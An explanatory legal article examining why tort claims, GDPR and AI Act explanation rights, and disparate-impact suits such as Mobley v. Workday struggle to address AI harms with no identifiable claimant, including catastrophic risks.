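# Individual rights and private lawsuits against AI harms that have no identifiable claimant

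## Legal claims and AI harms that leave no one to bring them

Individual rights and private lawsuits are among the main legal means of dealing with harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and the European Union. A person who is injured by an AI system, or whose rights a company breaches by using one, can complain to an authority or go to court, and the court can order the company to pay or to change what it does. These remedies require an identifiable claimant, meaning a particular person or body that can show it has been wronged or is about to be. Some AI harms have no such claimant. Election manipulation may damage a democracy without causing any one voter a personal loss to sue over. Catastrophic risks, which are chances of mass death or of damage too great for any company to pay for, may give nobody a claim before the catastrophe happens, and possibly not afterwards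 either.

### The parts of a private claim

Claims for injury by an AI system usually fall under tort law, which provides remedies for harm caused by wrongful or injurious conduct. In the United States this is mostly state law, and judges built much of it case by case. The most familiar tort is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. The defendant's duty corresponds to a right held by the plaintiff. For example, if a motorist has a duty to take reasonable care, a pedestrian has a right not to be harmed by the motorist's failure to take it.

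To prove cause, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably anticipate. Products liability, under which a commercial seller is liable for injuries from a defective product, does not require proof of carelessness, but it still requires proof of injury and cause. Moving from negligence to this stricter rule therefore helps only people the product has injured.

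Recent suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have identifiable claimants who allege specific losses. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced three suits in a San Francisco court that accuse the company of negligence resulting in mental health harms and the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The plaintiffs in these cases may still fail to prove breach or causation.

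A plaintiff who wins receives a remedy, such as damages or an injunction. Damages are money, normally enough to make up the loss, though in exceptional cases a court adds punitive damages to punish or deter. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts award damages after an injury but can grant an injunction to prevent one, so injunctions matter most where the feared harm would be irreversible.

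A plaintiff must also have standing, which means being a proper person to bring the case, usually because of a personal injury. US federal courts require an "injury in fact", meaning harm that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. EPIC's *Article III Standing* traces the modern form of this test to a 1992 Supreme Court decision. If the claim rests on a statute, the plaintiff also needs a private right of action, which is a rule that lets a private person sue over violations of that law. Legislatures often grant this right for only some violations. The R Street Institute's *Limiting a Private Right of Action in Federal Data Security and Privacy* explains that California's privacy law lets individuals sue over data breaches, while the state attorney general enforces the whole statute.

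California thus combines private enforcement, through suits or complaints by private persons and organisations, with public enforcement by a regulator, attorney general or prosecutor. The two often happen at the same time. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Public enforcers can act without an injured client. That August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of attorneys general demanded answers from the company after an AI security breach, saying that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes they enforce.

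### Individual, collective and societal harm

The rules above fit some kinds of harm better than others. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts AI harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm affects a person's interest. Collective harm affects the interests of a group and is the sum of the harms to its members. Societal harm affects an interest of society at large and cannot be broken down into harms to society's individual members.

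One of Smuha's examples involves all three kinds of harm. A biased facial recognition system that leads to wrongful discrimination against a person of colour harms that individual. The same treatment of many people of colour adds up to collective harm. It also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the discrimination damages that interest.

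Her second example is voter manipulation. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy used Facebook data to aim messages at people according to their psychology. A user whose data a company misuses has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. But the damage to the election also affects people who never shared any data, and any consent the user gave to the processing does not protect them. Her third example is officials' use of AI to help allocate welfare benefits, detect tax fraud or estimate the chance that an offender will offend again. A person who receives a wrong decision may be able to challenge it. But if officials cannot judge whether the system's output is justified, they become less accountable for the legality of their decisions, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with a court.

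The line between collective and societal harm is not obvious, since a society consists of people. Tan (2023) thought Smuha's account needed clarifying here and pictured society as a network, with people as dots and the trust and other ties between them as lines. Individual harm damages one dot, and collective harm damages many. Societal harm damages the lines, and can do so even when the people they connect are unhurt. The picture works well for political polarisation but less well for the rule of law, which is more than a set of relationships between pairs of citizens.

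On Smuha's definitions, a million deaths would be primarily a collective harm, because they are a million individual harms, though the collapse of institutions afterwards would be a societal harm. Each person who died would have had an interest that tort law already protects, so the shortage of claimants for catastrophic risk must have causes besides the one Smuha emphasises.

### How a claimant can be missing

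The simplest of these causes is that nobody has suffered harm yet. A developer might release a model that can give a student working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, but no one has so far asked for them. The developer may have been careless, but there is no injury. The harm has not "vested", a term that Kaminski (2023) takes from privacy scholarship in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. A plaintiff could seek an injunction, but would generally have to persuade the court that the harm was near and likely.

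Public rules can also depend on harm having already occurred. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss could therefore fall outside the definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models.

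A different obstacle arises when everyone is exposed equally. Under the US federal cases in Justia's *Substantial Interest*, an abstract injury that all citizens share gives none of them standing, although a concrete injury counts however many people have suffered it. In the voter manipulation example, a citizen whom nobody targeted, and who objects that the election was unfair, has the same complaint as every other citizen. The company may also have broken no rule. Lund, in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, observes that ranking and recommendation systems can change behaviour across a population gradually and lawfully, which makes the effect hard to tie to a particular actor or breach.

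People may also suffer harm and be unable to discover or prove it. Kaminski discusses NarxCare, a prescription monitoring program that gives patients a risk score for misuse of drugs such as opioids. Critics fear that such scores can disadvantage women, because diagnostic records may count against people with trauma from abuse. A patient who leaves a clinic without pain relief may never learn that a score existed or be able to prove that it changed the doctor's decision. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem and adds two more reasons why people with a valid claim do not bring it. The loss may be too small to justify the cost of a case (the threshold problem), or they may have accepted the practice in return for some personal benefit (the egocentrism problem). Harm is even harder to prove when several firms built the components, several departments used the system, and several institutions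 acted on the results.

Finally, a catastrophe can remove the plaintiffs, money or courts that a lawsuit depends on. If an engineered pandemic that began with a model's advice killed nearly everyone, few victims or heirs would remain to sue. A smaller disaster might leave millions of plaintiffs and a developer that could pay only a tiny part of what it owed. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. An AI-assisted attack on power and communications could stop the courts from sitting. A developer's limited ability to pay also weakens deterrence, because the threat of damages beyond a company's total assets gives it no further reason to take care. Kolt (2024) argues more broadly that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their technologies cause, and concludes that the case for regulation is strong.

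### An invented example

Invented figures make it easier to see how these obstacles combine. Imagine a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills one million people, in a country of 330 million, with the risk spread evenly over the population. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the toll:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year.

The risk to any one resident is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the chance of being among the dead:

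1/10,000 × 1,000,000/330,000,000 = about 1 in 3.3 million a year.

An ordinary defective product that kills 100 people every year has the same expected toll as the model. But it leaves about 100 bereaved families annually, each with a possible claim, and the manufacturer and everyone else learn from the resulting cases that something is wrong. On average, the model leaves no bereaved families in 9,999 years out of 10,000. In those years no one can point to an injury, and every resident faces the same danger. A plaintiff would also have to prove the figure of 1 in 10,000, which nobody could work out from past accidents for a real model.

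Money is just as much of an obstacle. If preventing one death is worth $10 million (another invented figure), each resident's share of the yearly risk is worth about $3, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, although the total for the country is $1 billion a year. If the disaster happened, compensation at the same rate would come to $10 trillion, and a developer with $1 trillion in assets could pay only a tenth of it.

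### Two starting points for AI law

Lawmakers and campaigners have disagreed for years about whether AI regulation should start from people's rights or from the technology's risks. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021) is the clearest statement of the rights-based view. The digital rights organisation Access Now published it shortly before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It objects that a risk-based law would have companies weigh their own operational risks against other people's fundamental rights, with every incentive to understate the danger. It calls rights "non-negotiable" and argues that people hold them at every level of risk. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of similar groups, republished the piece.

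In addition to lawsuits, Access Now wanted anyone developing or deploying an AI system, in any sector, to have to show through an impact assessment that the system did not violate human rights. It also wanted bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, which it believed no safeguard could make acceptable. One worry was that officials might wrongly label a dangerous system "low risk", allowing it to escape proper oversight.

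After the Commission published its draft in April 2021, 114 civil society organisations issued a joint statement calling the draft's approach to risk "dysfunctional" (Amnesty International, 2021). AlgorithmWatch, which wrote the statement with EDRi, Access Now and others, explained that the draft sorted systems into risk categories in advance, although the danger also depends on the context of use. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign also wanted redress for people harmed by AI systems.

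Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) credited campaigners with winning fundamental rights impact assessments in the final Act, but complained that it required deployers to list the risks to people without explicitly requiring them to prevent those risks. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that the Act undermines its protection of human rights by departing from the GDPR's rights-based model. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, reads the Act more favourably, as a risk-based framework in which fundamental rights act as legal thresholds.

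Supporters of regulating AI in advance point first to the weaknesses of litigation. Kaminski, who has made some of these arguments herself, sets out the usual case. AI systems are opaque, so causation is hard to prove after a harm occurs. Their designers may not foresee what they will do. Expert evidence is expensive, and many people already struggle to get into court. The harms may be latent, or small for each person but large in total, and addressing them may require trade-offs across society that a judge hearing a dispute between two parties is badly placed to make. A regulator can act on a system's design before anyone is hurt and without tracing an injury to its source. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, go further and support regulating AI as a technology, not just its particular uses.

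Kaminski's article is mainly a warning about the drawbacks of this choice. Risk regulators usually assume that people will use the technology and try to fix it, so they give little attention to the option of not using it. Risk regulation handles measurable dangers better than injuries to dignity or fairness, and it can make political decisions look like technical ones. It often provides no compensation to the people it fails to protect. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information about what is going wrong. Working closely with companies to keep the rules up to date can lead to capture, where the industry steers its regulator.

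The two positions overlap, since Access Now wants assessments before deployment and Kaminski values the recourse that liability gives injured people. The invented model is a hard case for both. Anyone applying a rights-based law would have to decide whether a yearly risk of 1 in 3.3 million violates anyone's right to life and, if it does, why many ordinary activities with larger risks do not. A regulator could weigh 100 expected deaths against the model's benefits, but only if the estimate were reliable. Kaminski's discussion of complex systems gives reason to doubt that it would be, because rare, very large failures are more likely in such systems than in simpler technologies, and nobody can say precisely what those failures will be.

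## Rights to an explanation and to contest a decision

EU law lets people question automated decisions about them. For example, someone refused a loan by an automated system can ask how it reached the result and, in many cases, make a human reconsider. Neither step requires a lawsuit or proof of injury, so people can use these rights more cheaply and sooner than tort claims. But the rights apply only when a system makes a decision about an identifiable person, and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) may endanger millions of people without doing so.

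### The GDPR rights

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Only a "data subject", an identifiable individual whose personal data an organisation uses, can invoke Article 22.

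Organisations may make such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide similar safeguards.

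Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the information they need to challenge a decision. On request, an organisation must disclose that it makes decisions of this kind and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. The disclosure does not change the decision, but someone who learns from it that the decision rested on wrong data can use other GDPR rights to make the organisation correct or erase the data, and can seek compensation.

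These provisions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026) objected that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states then dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The GDPR amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026), so the original wording of Article 22 still applied then.

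### What counts as a decision

Automated assessments often pass from one company to another, which makes it unclear who made the decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose score was at issue. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ sued the authority in Wiesbaden.

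The CJEU held that producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

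The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not an individual invokes it. A regulator could therefore act against unlawful scoring before anyone complained, which matters for harms that have no claimant. But the regulator would still have to find automated decisions about people.

### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. CK still received nothing more, because the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. Yet the information the agency had given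 her suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found that Article 15(1)(h) confers "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a formula or describing every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in the data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had closed one of her three credit cards.

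A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot bar access in every case that involves a trade secret.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended disclosing more, including the formula and a set of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU's standard helps a person understand her own result but gives her little means of auditing the system.

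### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that, unlike Article 22, does not require the decision to be fully automated or to use personal data (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The Commission's 2021 draft, which civil society groups had criticised, did not include this right, and Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, call the addition of individual rights a significant step. A person can invoke it when a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, makes a decision about them based on output from a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

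Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing, except for the safety components of critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists this infrastructure as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A failure in these systems could injure many people at once, though it would seldom involve a decision about a particular person anyway.

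Article 86 contains no power to reverse a decision. BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must allow people to challenge the result, but the challenge needs another legal basis, such as Article 22 of the GDPR or discrimination law. Article 85 allows complaints to a regulator about breaches of the Act. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For this reason, an article from the research consortium AlgoSoc expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR.

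Article 86 probably has little effect before 2 December 2027, though the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The article depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones those rules until December 2027. The AI part of the omnibus, which became law in July 2026, changed neither the wording of Article 86 nor the Act's general start date.

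The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. On the face of the text, a bank could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring system after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

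### A refused loan, from request to correction

Pi and Proctor divide the pursuit of a remedy into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to take it, collecting evidence, and responding to the outcome. In an invented example, a bank refuses a woman a loan because a credit agency has given her a low score. She first has to find out that the bank relied on an automated score. She can then ask the agency for an explanation, because the score itself counts as a decision after SCHUFA. The agency answers that an unpaid phone bill lowered her score the most and that she would have passed without it. If she paid the bill, her receipt is the evidence. The agency corrects the entry and calculates a new score, and she asks the bank to have an employee review her application. The bank may then lend to her or refuse for another reason, because none of these rights guarantees her a loan.

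The real case took much longer. The applicant applied to borrow €5,000 in July 2018, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA gave the applicant a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. The applicant complained to the regulator in October 2018. The Wiesbaden court did not rule until November 2025, after the CJEU had decided both the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases.

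The Wiesbaden judges held that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence and explain how changes in them would alter the score, but may keep its formulas secret. They told the regulator to intervene without specifying how, and they allowed an appeal. The applicant had won the right to an explanation after more than seven years, but SCHUFA said it had already erased the score. Some other German courts have gone further. IamExpat reports in *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a court in Bremen held that an automated SCHUFA score is unlawful if it has a negative legal effect on the person.

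### Two views of what these rights are worth

Kaminski, whose warnings about risk regulation appear above, is also a leading advocate of individual challenges. US proposals at the time concentrated on regulating whole systems in advance when she and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. Their model is due process, the principle that someone facing a serious decision should have notice of it and a fair chance to answer. A challenge can correct mistakes, and it also treats the person as someone who deserves reasons.

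Kaminski and Urban write much about how a right to contest should work. A legislature can write precise rules or a broad standard. It can regulate only the procedure for a challenge, or also specify when the challenger should win. Article 22 leaves most of this open. It includes a right to contest but sets out neither a procedure nor a test for success, so a company could hear every objection and reject them all.

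Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more sceptical in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, published in 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect. They found the law unclear about when anyone could claim an explanation, and doubted that the explanations computer scientists could produce would match what the law meant by meaningful information. More broadly, they worried about a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use what they learn. Data protection rights also belong to individuals, although algorithmic harm often comes from how a system classifies groups. The AI Act has a similar mismatch. It recognises risks to groups, but a post on the Transformative Private Law blog points out that it leaves compensation mostly to individuals and consumers.

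The CJEU's 2025 ruling removed some of the legal doubt that Edwards and Veale had raised, but the SCHUFA applicant's seven years in the legal system support their concern about time and expertise. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including impact assessments, certification and the duty to design systems with privacy in mind. None of these tools requires a complaint, so they are a better starting point for risks that have no claimant.

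Pi and Proctor agree with Kaminski and Urban that AI governance concentrates too much on prevention and neglects people whom AI has already harmed. But they define redress as a response to harm that has happened, and they want it to supplement prevention, so someone who accepts their whole argument can still think that redress does little about a catastrophe.

### A model that could help make a pathogen

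Suppose a developer has released the model discussed earlier, which can give a student instructions for a dangerous pathogen. A resident of the student's city, who has never used the model, wants to know why the developer considered it safe and wants the developer to withdraw it. She tries to invoke the same rights as the borrower did.

| Provision | What it needs | Refused loan | Model that could help make a pathogen |
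|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | An automated decision about a person, with significant effects | The credit score, or the refusal itself | Staff choose to release the model, and their choice is not a decision about the resident |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Personal data used in such a decision | The payment history and other data behind the score | No decision uses her data, so there is no "logic involved" to explain |
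| AI Act Article 86 | A decision about a person that relies on an Annex III high-risk system | The refusal, if the bank relies on a credit-scoring system that the Act covers | No deployer has decided anything about her, and Annex III does not list answering biology questions |
| Right to contest (Article 22(3)) | A decision that someone can reconsider | A person at the bank or agency can look again | There is nothing to reverse |

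The resident might try to get around these obstacles by arguing that her old social media posts are in the training data. If they are, she would be a data subject and could ask what personal data the developer holds. But the model's knowledge of biology doesn't come from her posts, so erasing them wouldn't reduce the danger. She could also point out that an employer uses the same model to sort job applications, but a rejected applicant might obtain an explanation only of the rejection.

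Waiting does not help her either. In tort law, people who have no claim today may gain one when the harm occurs. If the student carried out an attack, the victims would have injuries to sue over, but there would still be no automated decision about them to explain.

The developer's own safeguards could give somebody a usable claim. For example, an automated safety system might close a biologist's account after she asks about viruses. If losing the account affects her seriously enough, she could invoke Article 22 and, where the developer relies on its contract with her, demand that a person review the closure. These rights can therefore help people whom a safeguard wrongly restricts, but not people endangered by the lack of one. A developer that responded only to such claims would only have reason to loosen its filters.

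### Can many requests expose a dangerous system?

The best reply on behalf of individual rights is that, although each explanation concerns one person, thousands of them might reveal a fault in the whole system, and correcting it would protect people who never complained. A single case can also have wide effects, because when the CJEU interprets EU law for one national court, other national courts with a similar issue must follow that interpretation (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

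SCHUFA, which holds records on 67.9 million people, provides some evidence for this reply. In April 2025 it announced a new score that uses 12 criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors, according to PPC Land. A central aim of the new score was to let consumers reproduce or verify their own scores, according to PwC Legal. It was introduced on 17 March 2026. By 20 April more than 900,000 new users had registered with SCHUFA and its consumer platform bonify, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. People who had never asked for an explanation could now see how the agency rated them.

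It is unclear how much of this the litigation caused. SCHUFA announced the new score after both CJEU rulings but seven months before the Wiesbaden court's order, so that order did not compel the announcement.

Only about 25% of the companies that used SCHUFA's older industry scores have switched to its new score, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, and the agency expects about half of its customers to have switched by the end of 2026. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints from people whose ratings fell from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. Enough such complaints might expose a fault in the new score, or they might only show that it uses a different scale.

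Requests worked in these cases because the problem showed up in ordinary use. Imagine a scoring system that treats 1% of applicants wrongly. If 300 applicants chosen at random obtain explanations good enough to reveal an error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = about 95%.

If a model gave usable instructions for a pathogen in one conversation out of every billion, a random sample of a million conversations would have only about a 0.1% chance of including such an answer. Requests for an explanation would not be a random sample, either. Borrowers complain because a result hurts them, but a student who received the instructions would have no complaint and good reason to keep quiet.

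Individual requests could still provide indirect evidence about a developer. The Vienna court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation did not match what its system had done. If a frontier developer repeatedly gave explanations that turned out to be false, a regulator might reasonably doubt how well the company understood its models in general. That would be a reason to inspect the models, but it would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. To find out, testers have to deliberately ask the model for dangerous help under controlled conditions, preferably before release. Articles 15, 22 and 86 do not let anyone demand such a test.

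## Discrimination claims and class actions

Discrimination law comes closer than explanation rights to letting people complain as a group. One rejected applicant can rarely tell whether bias was the reason, but comparing thousands of applicants may reveal bias, and a class action lets a few of them sue on behalf of the rest. The members of the group must still share a characteristic that the law protects.

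### How a disparate-impact claim works

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer turns someone away because of her race. Disparate impact requires no intent and occurs when an apparently neutral practice, such as a test or a scoring program, disadvantages a protected group and the employer cannot justify using it. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company had required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them could do well.

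A plaintiff starts with a protected group, whose members share a trait named in the statute, such as race, sex, disability or an age of 40 or more. She compares how often an employer's practice selects members of that group with how often it selects other people. If she finds a significant disparity and shows that the practice caused it, the employer has to justify the practice. In race and sex cases, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win if the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served it as well with less disparity. Age claims are easier to defend because the employer only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

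The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, has a rule of thumb for the size of the disparity, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes. Under this "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. Suppose 400 people under 40 and 200 people aged 40 or over apply for jobs, and a program passes 120 of the younger applicants and 42 of the older ones to a recruiter. The rates are

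120/400 = 30% and 42/200 = 21%,

and the ratio between them is

21/30 = 0.70.

The program fails the test. It would have had to pass 48 older applicants to reach 0.80.

The rule is crude when the number of applicants is very small or very large. If only 40 younger and 20 older people apply, and the program passes 12 and 4 of them, the ratio is even lower, at 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap. With a million applicants in each group and pass rates of 30% and 27%, the ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the rule, yet 30,000 fewer older people get through, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

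### Equal risks and unprotected groups

The invented model described earlier puts every resident at the same risk, so the ratio of risk between any two groups is 1, and it would still be 1 if the risk rose a thousandfold. Disparate impact analysis compares groups, so it cannot be used to identify a danger that everyone shares equally.

A real catastrophe would probably not affect all groups equally. An engineered pandemic might threaten older people more, giving them a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, against 1 in 4 million for the young. But the four-fifths rule compares rates of a good outcome, which here means surviving the year. Those rates are 99.9999% and 99.999975%, so their ratio is 0.99999925, far above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Comparing the risks of death directly would show a fourfold difference, but the plaintiffs would still have to fit the release of a model into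 discrimination law, which covers particular fields such as employment and housing. Even if they won, the developer could in principle remove the disparity by raising the risk to the young instead of lowering the risk to older people.

Other people face a disparity but belong to a group that no statute protects. An algorithm might give low scores to everyone who applies late at night, or whose past jobs form a pattern that no human recruiter would notice. A disparate-impact claim fails at its first step unless membership in the group correlates with race, sex, age or another protected trait.

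The Transformative Private Law post mentioned above calls these "inferred groups". It contrasts them with organised groups, such as associations and minorities that know they exist, and with vulnerable groups, such as children, that legislators have already singled out. A model may label someone a "likely defaulter" or a "susceptible user" without that person knowing, and the group's membership can change whenever the model's predictions change. Members therefore have trouble finding one another, and a court would have trouble describing the group.

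### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US test of disparate-impact law against AI hiring tools. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs say raises doubts about whether a person had reviewed the applications. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' current workforces and so teaches it to repeat existing biases. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing.

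Mobley sued the software company, Workday, instead of the employers. This gave the plaintiffs one defendant and one set of tools to examine, but they had to explain why a company that doesn't hire anyone on its customers' behalf could be liable for discrimination in hiring. They argued that Workday was the employers' agent because employers had delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. The court found this theory plausible and let the disparate-impact claims proceed, but rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate.

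Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed the age claim to proceed for now as a nationwide collective action, which resembles a class action except that each person has to opt in. The collective consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The employer must also have received the result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. An employer's own filter does not count. Lin compared this to an employer sorting applicants by age in a spreadsheet, for which the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable.

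Workday objected that employers configure the software differently and that applicants vary in their qualifications. Lin thought the main question, whether the AI system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for all the applicants. Statistics could answer it for the whole group even if the effect was stronger at some employers. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination were no reason to withhold notice from the people affected.

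The ruling was a modest victory. Mobley needed only substantial allegations, not proof, to win conditional certification, a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar." The immediate effect was that other applicants would hear about the case.

Lin's account of the injury is more unusual. An applicant who wants an injunction is injured by having to compete on unequal terms, provided she intends to apply through Workday again. She does not have to show that she was qualified, or that she would have got the job under a fair system. A claim for damages may require more. On this view, exposure to a biased system is an injury even if the system never changed an outcome. This reasoning does not extend to residents who all face the same catastrophic risk, because the injury consists of being worse off than a competitor.

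In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, although two federal appeals courts had ruled that they cannot. HR Dive (2026) reports both sides of the argument. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint did not explain how the software could have disadvantaged a cancer survivor with asthma. The plaintiffs revised the complaint to allege that the tools detected gaps in employment and patterns of medical leave that often go with such conditions. According to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Lin let the revised claim proceed in June. She also let the claims under California law continue, because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there.

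The disability claim shows how an inferred group can sometimes obtain protection. People with employment gaps are not a protected group, so the plaintiffs had to connect the gaps to disability, which the statute protects. This argument would not help someone whose gap came from a year of travelling.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that the three features in dispute came from two companies, were trained on different data and work only when an employer switches them on. It also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion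 on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has made no findings on these points.

The point about the expert could be serious, since disparity and causation are both elements of the claim. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Rejections would therefore be common at both groups of employers whether or not the AI was biased, so a list of rejections is weak evidence without a comparison of rejection rates by age.

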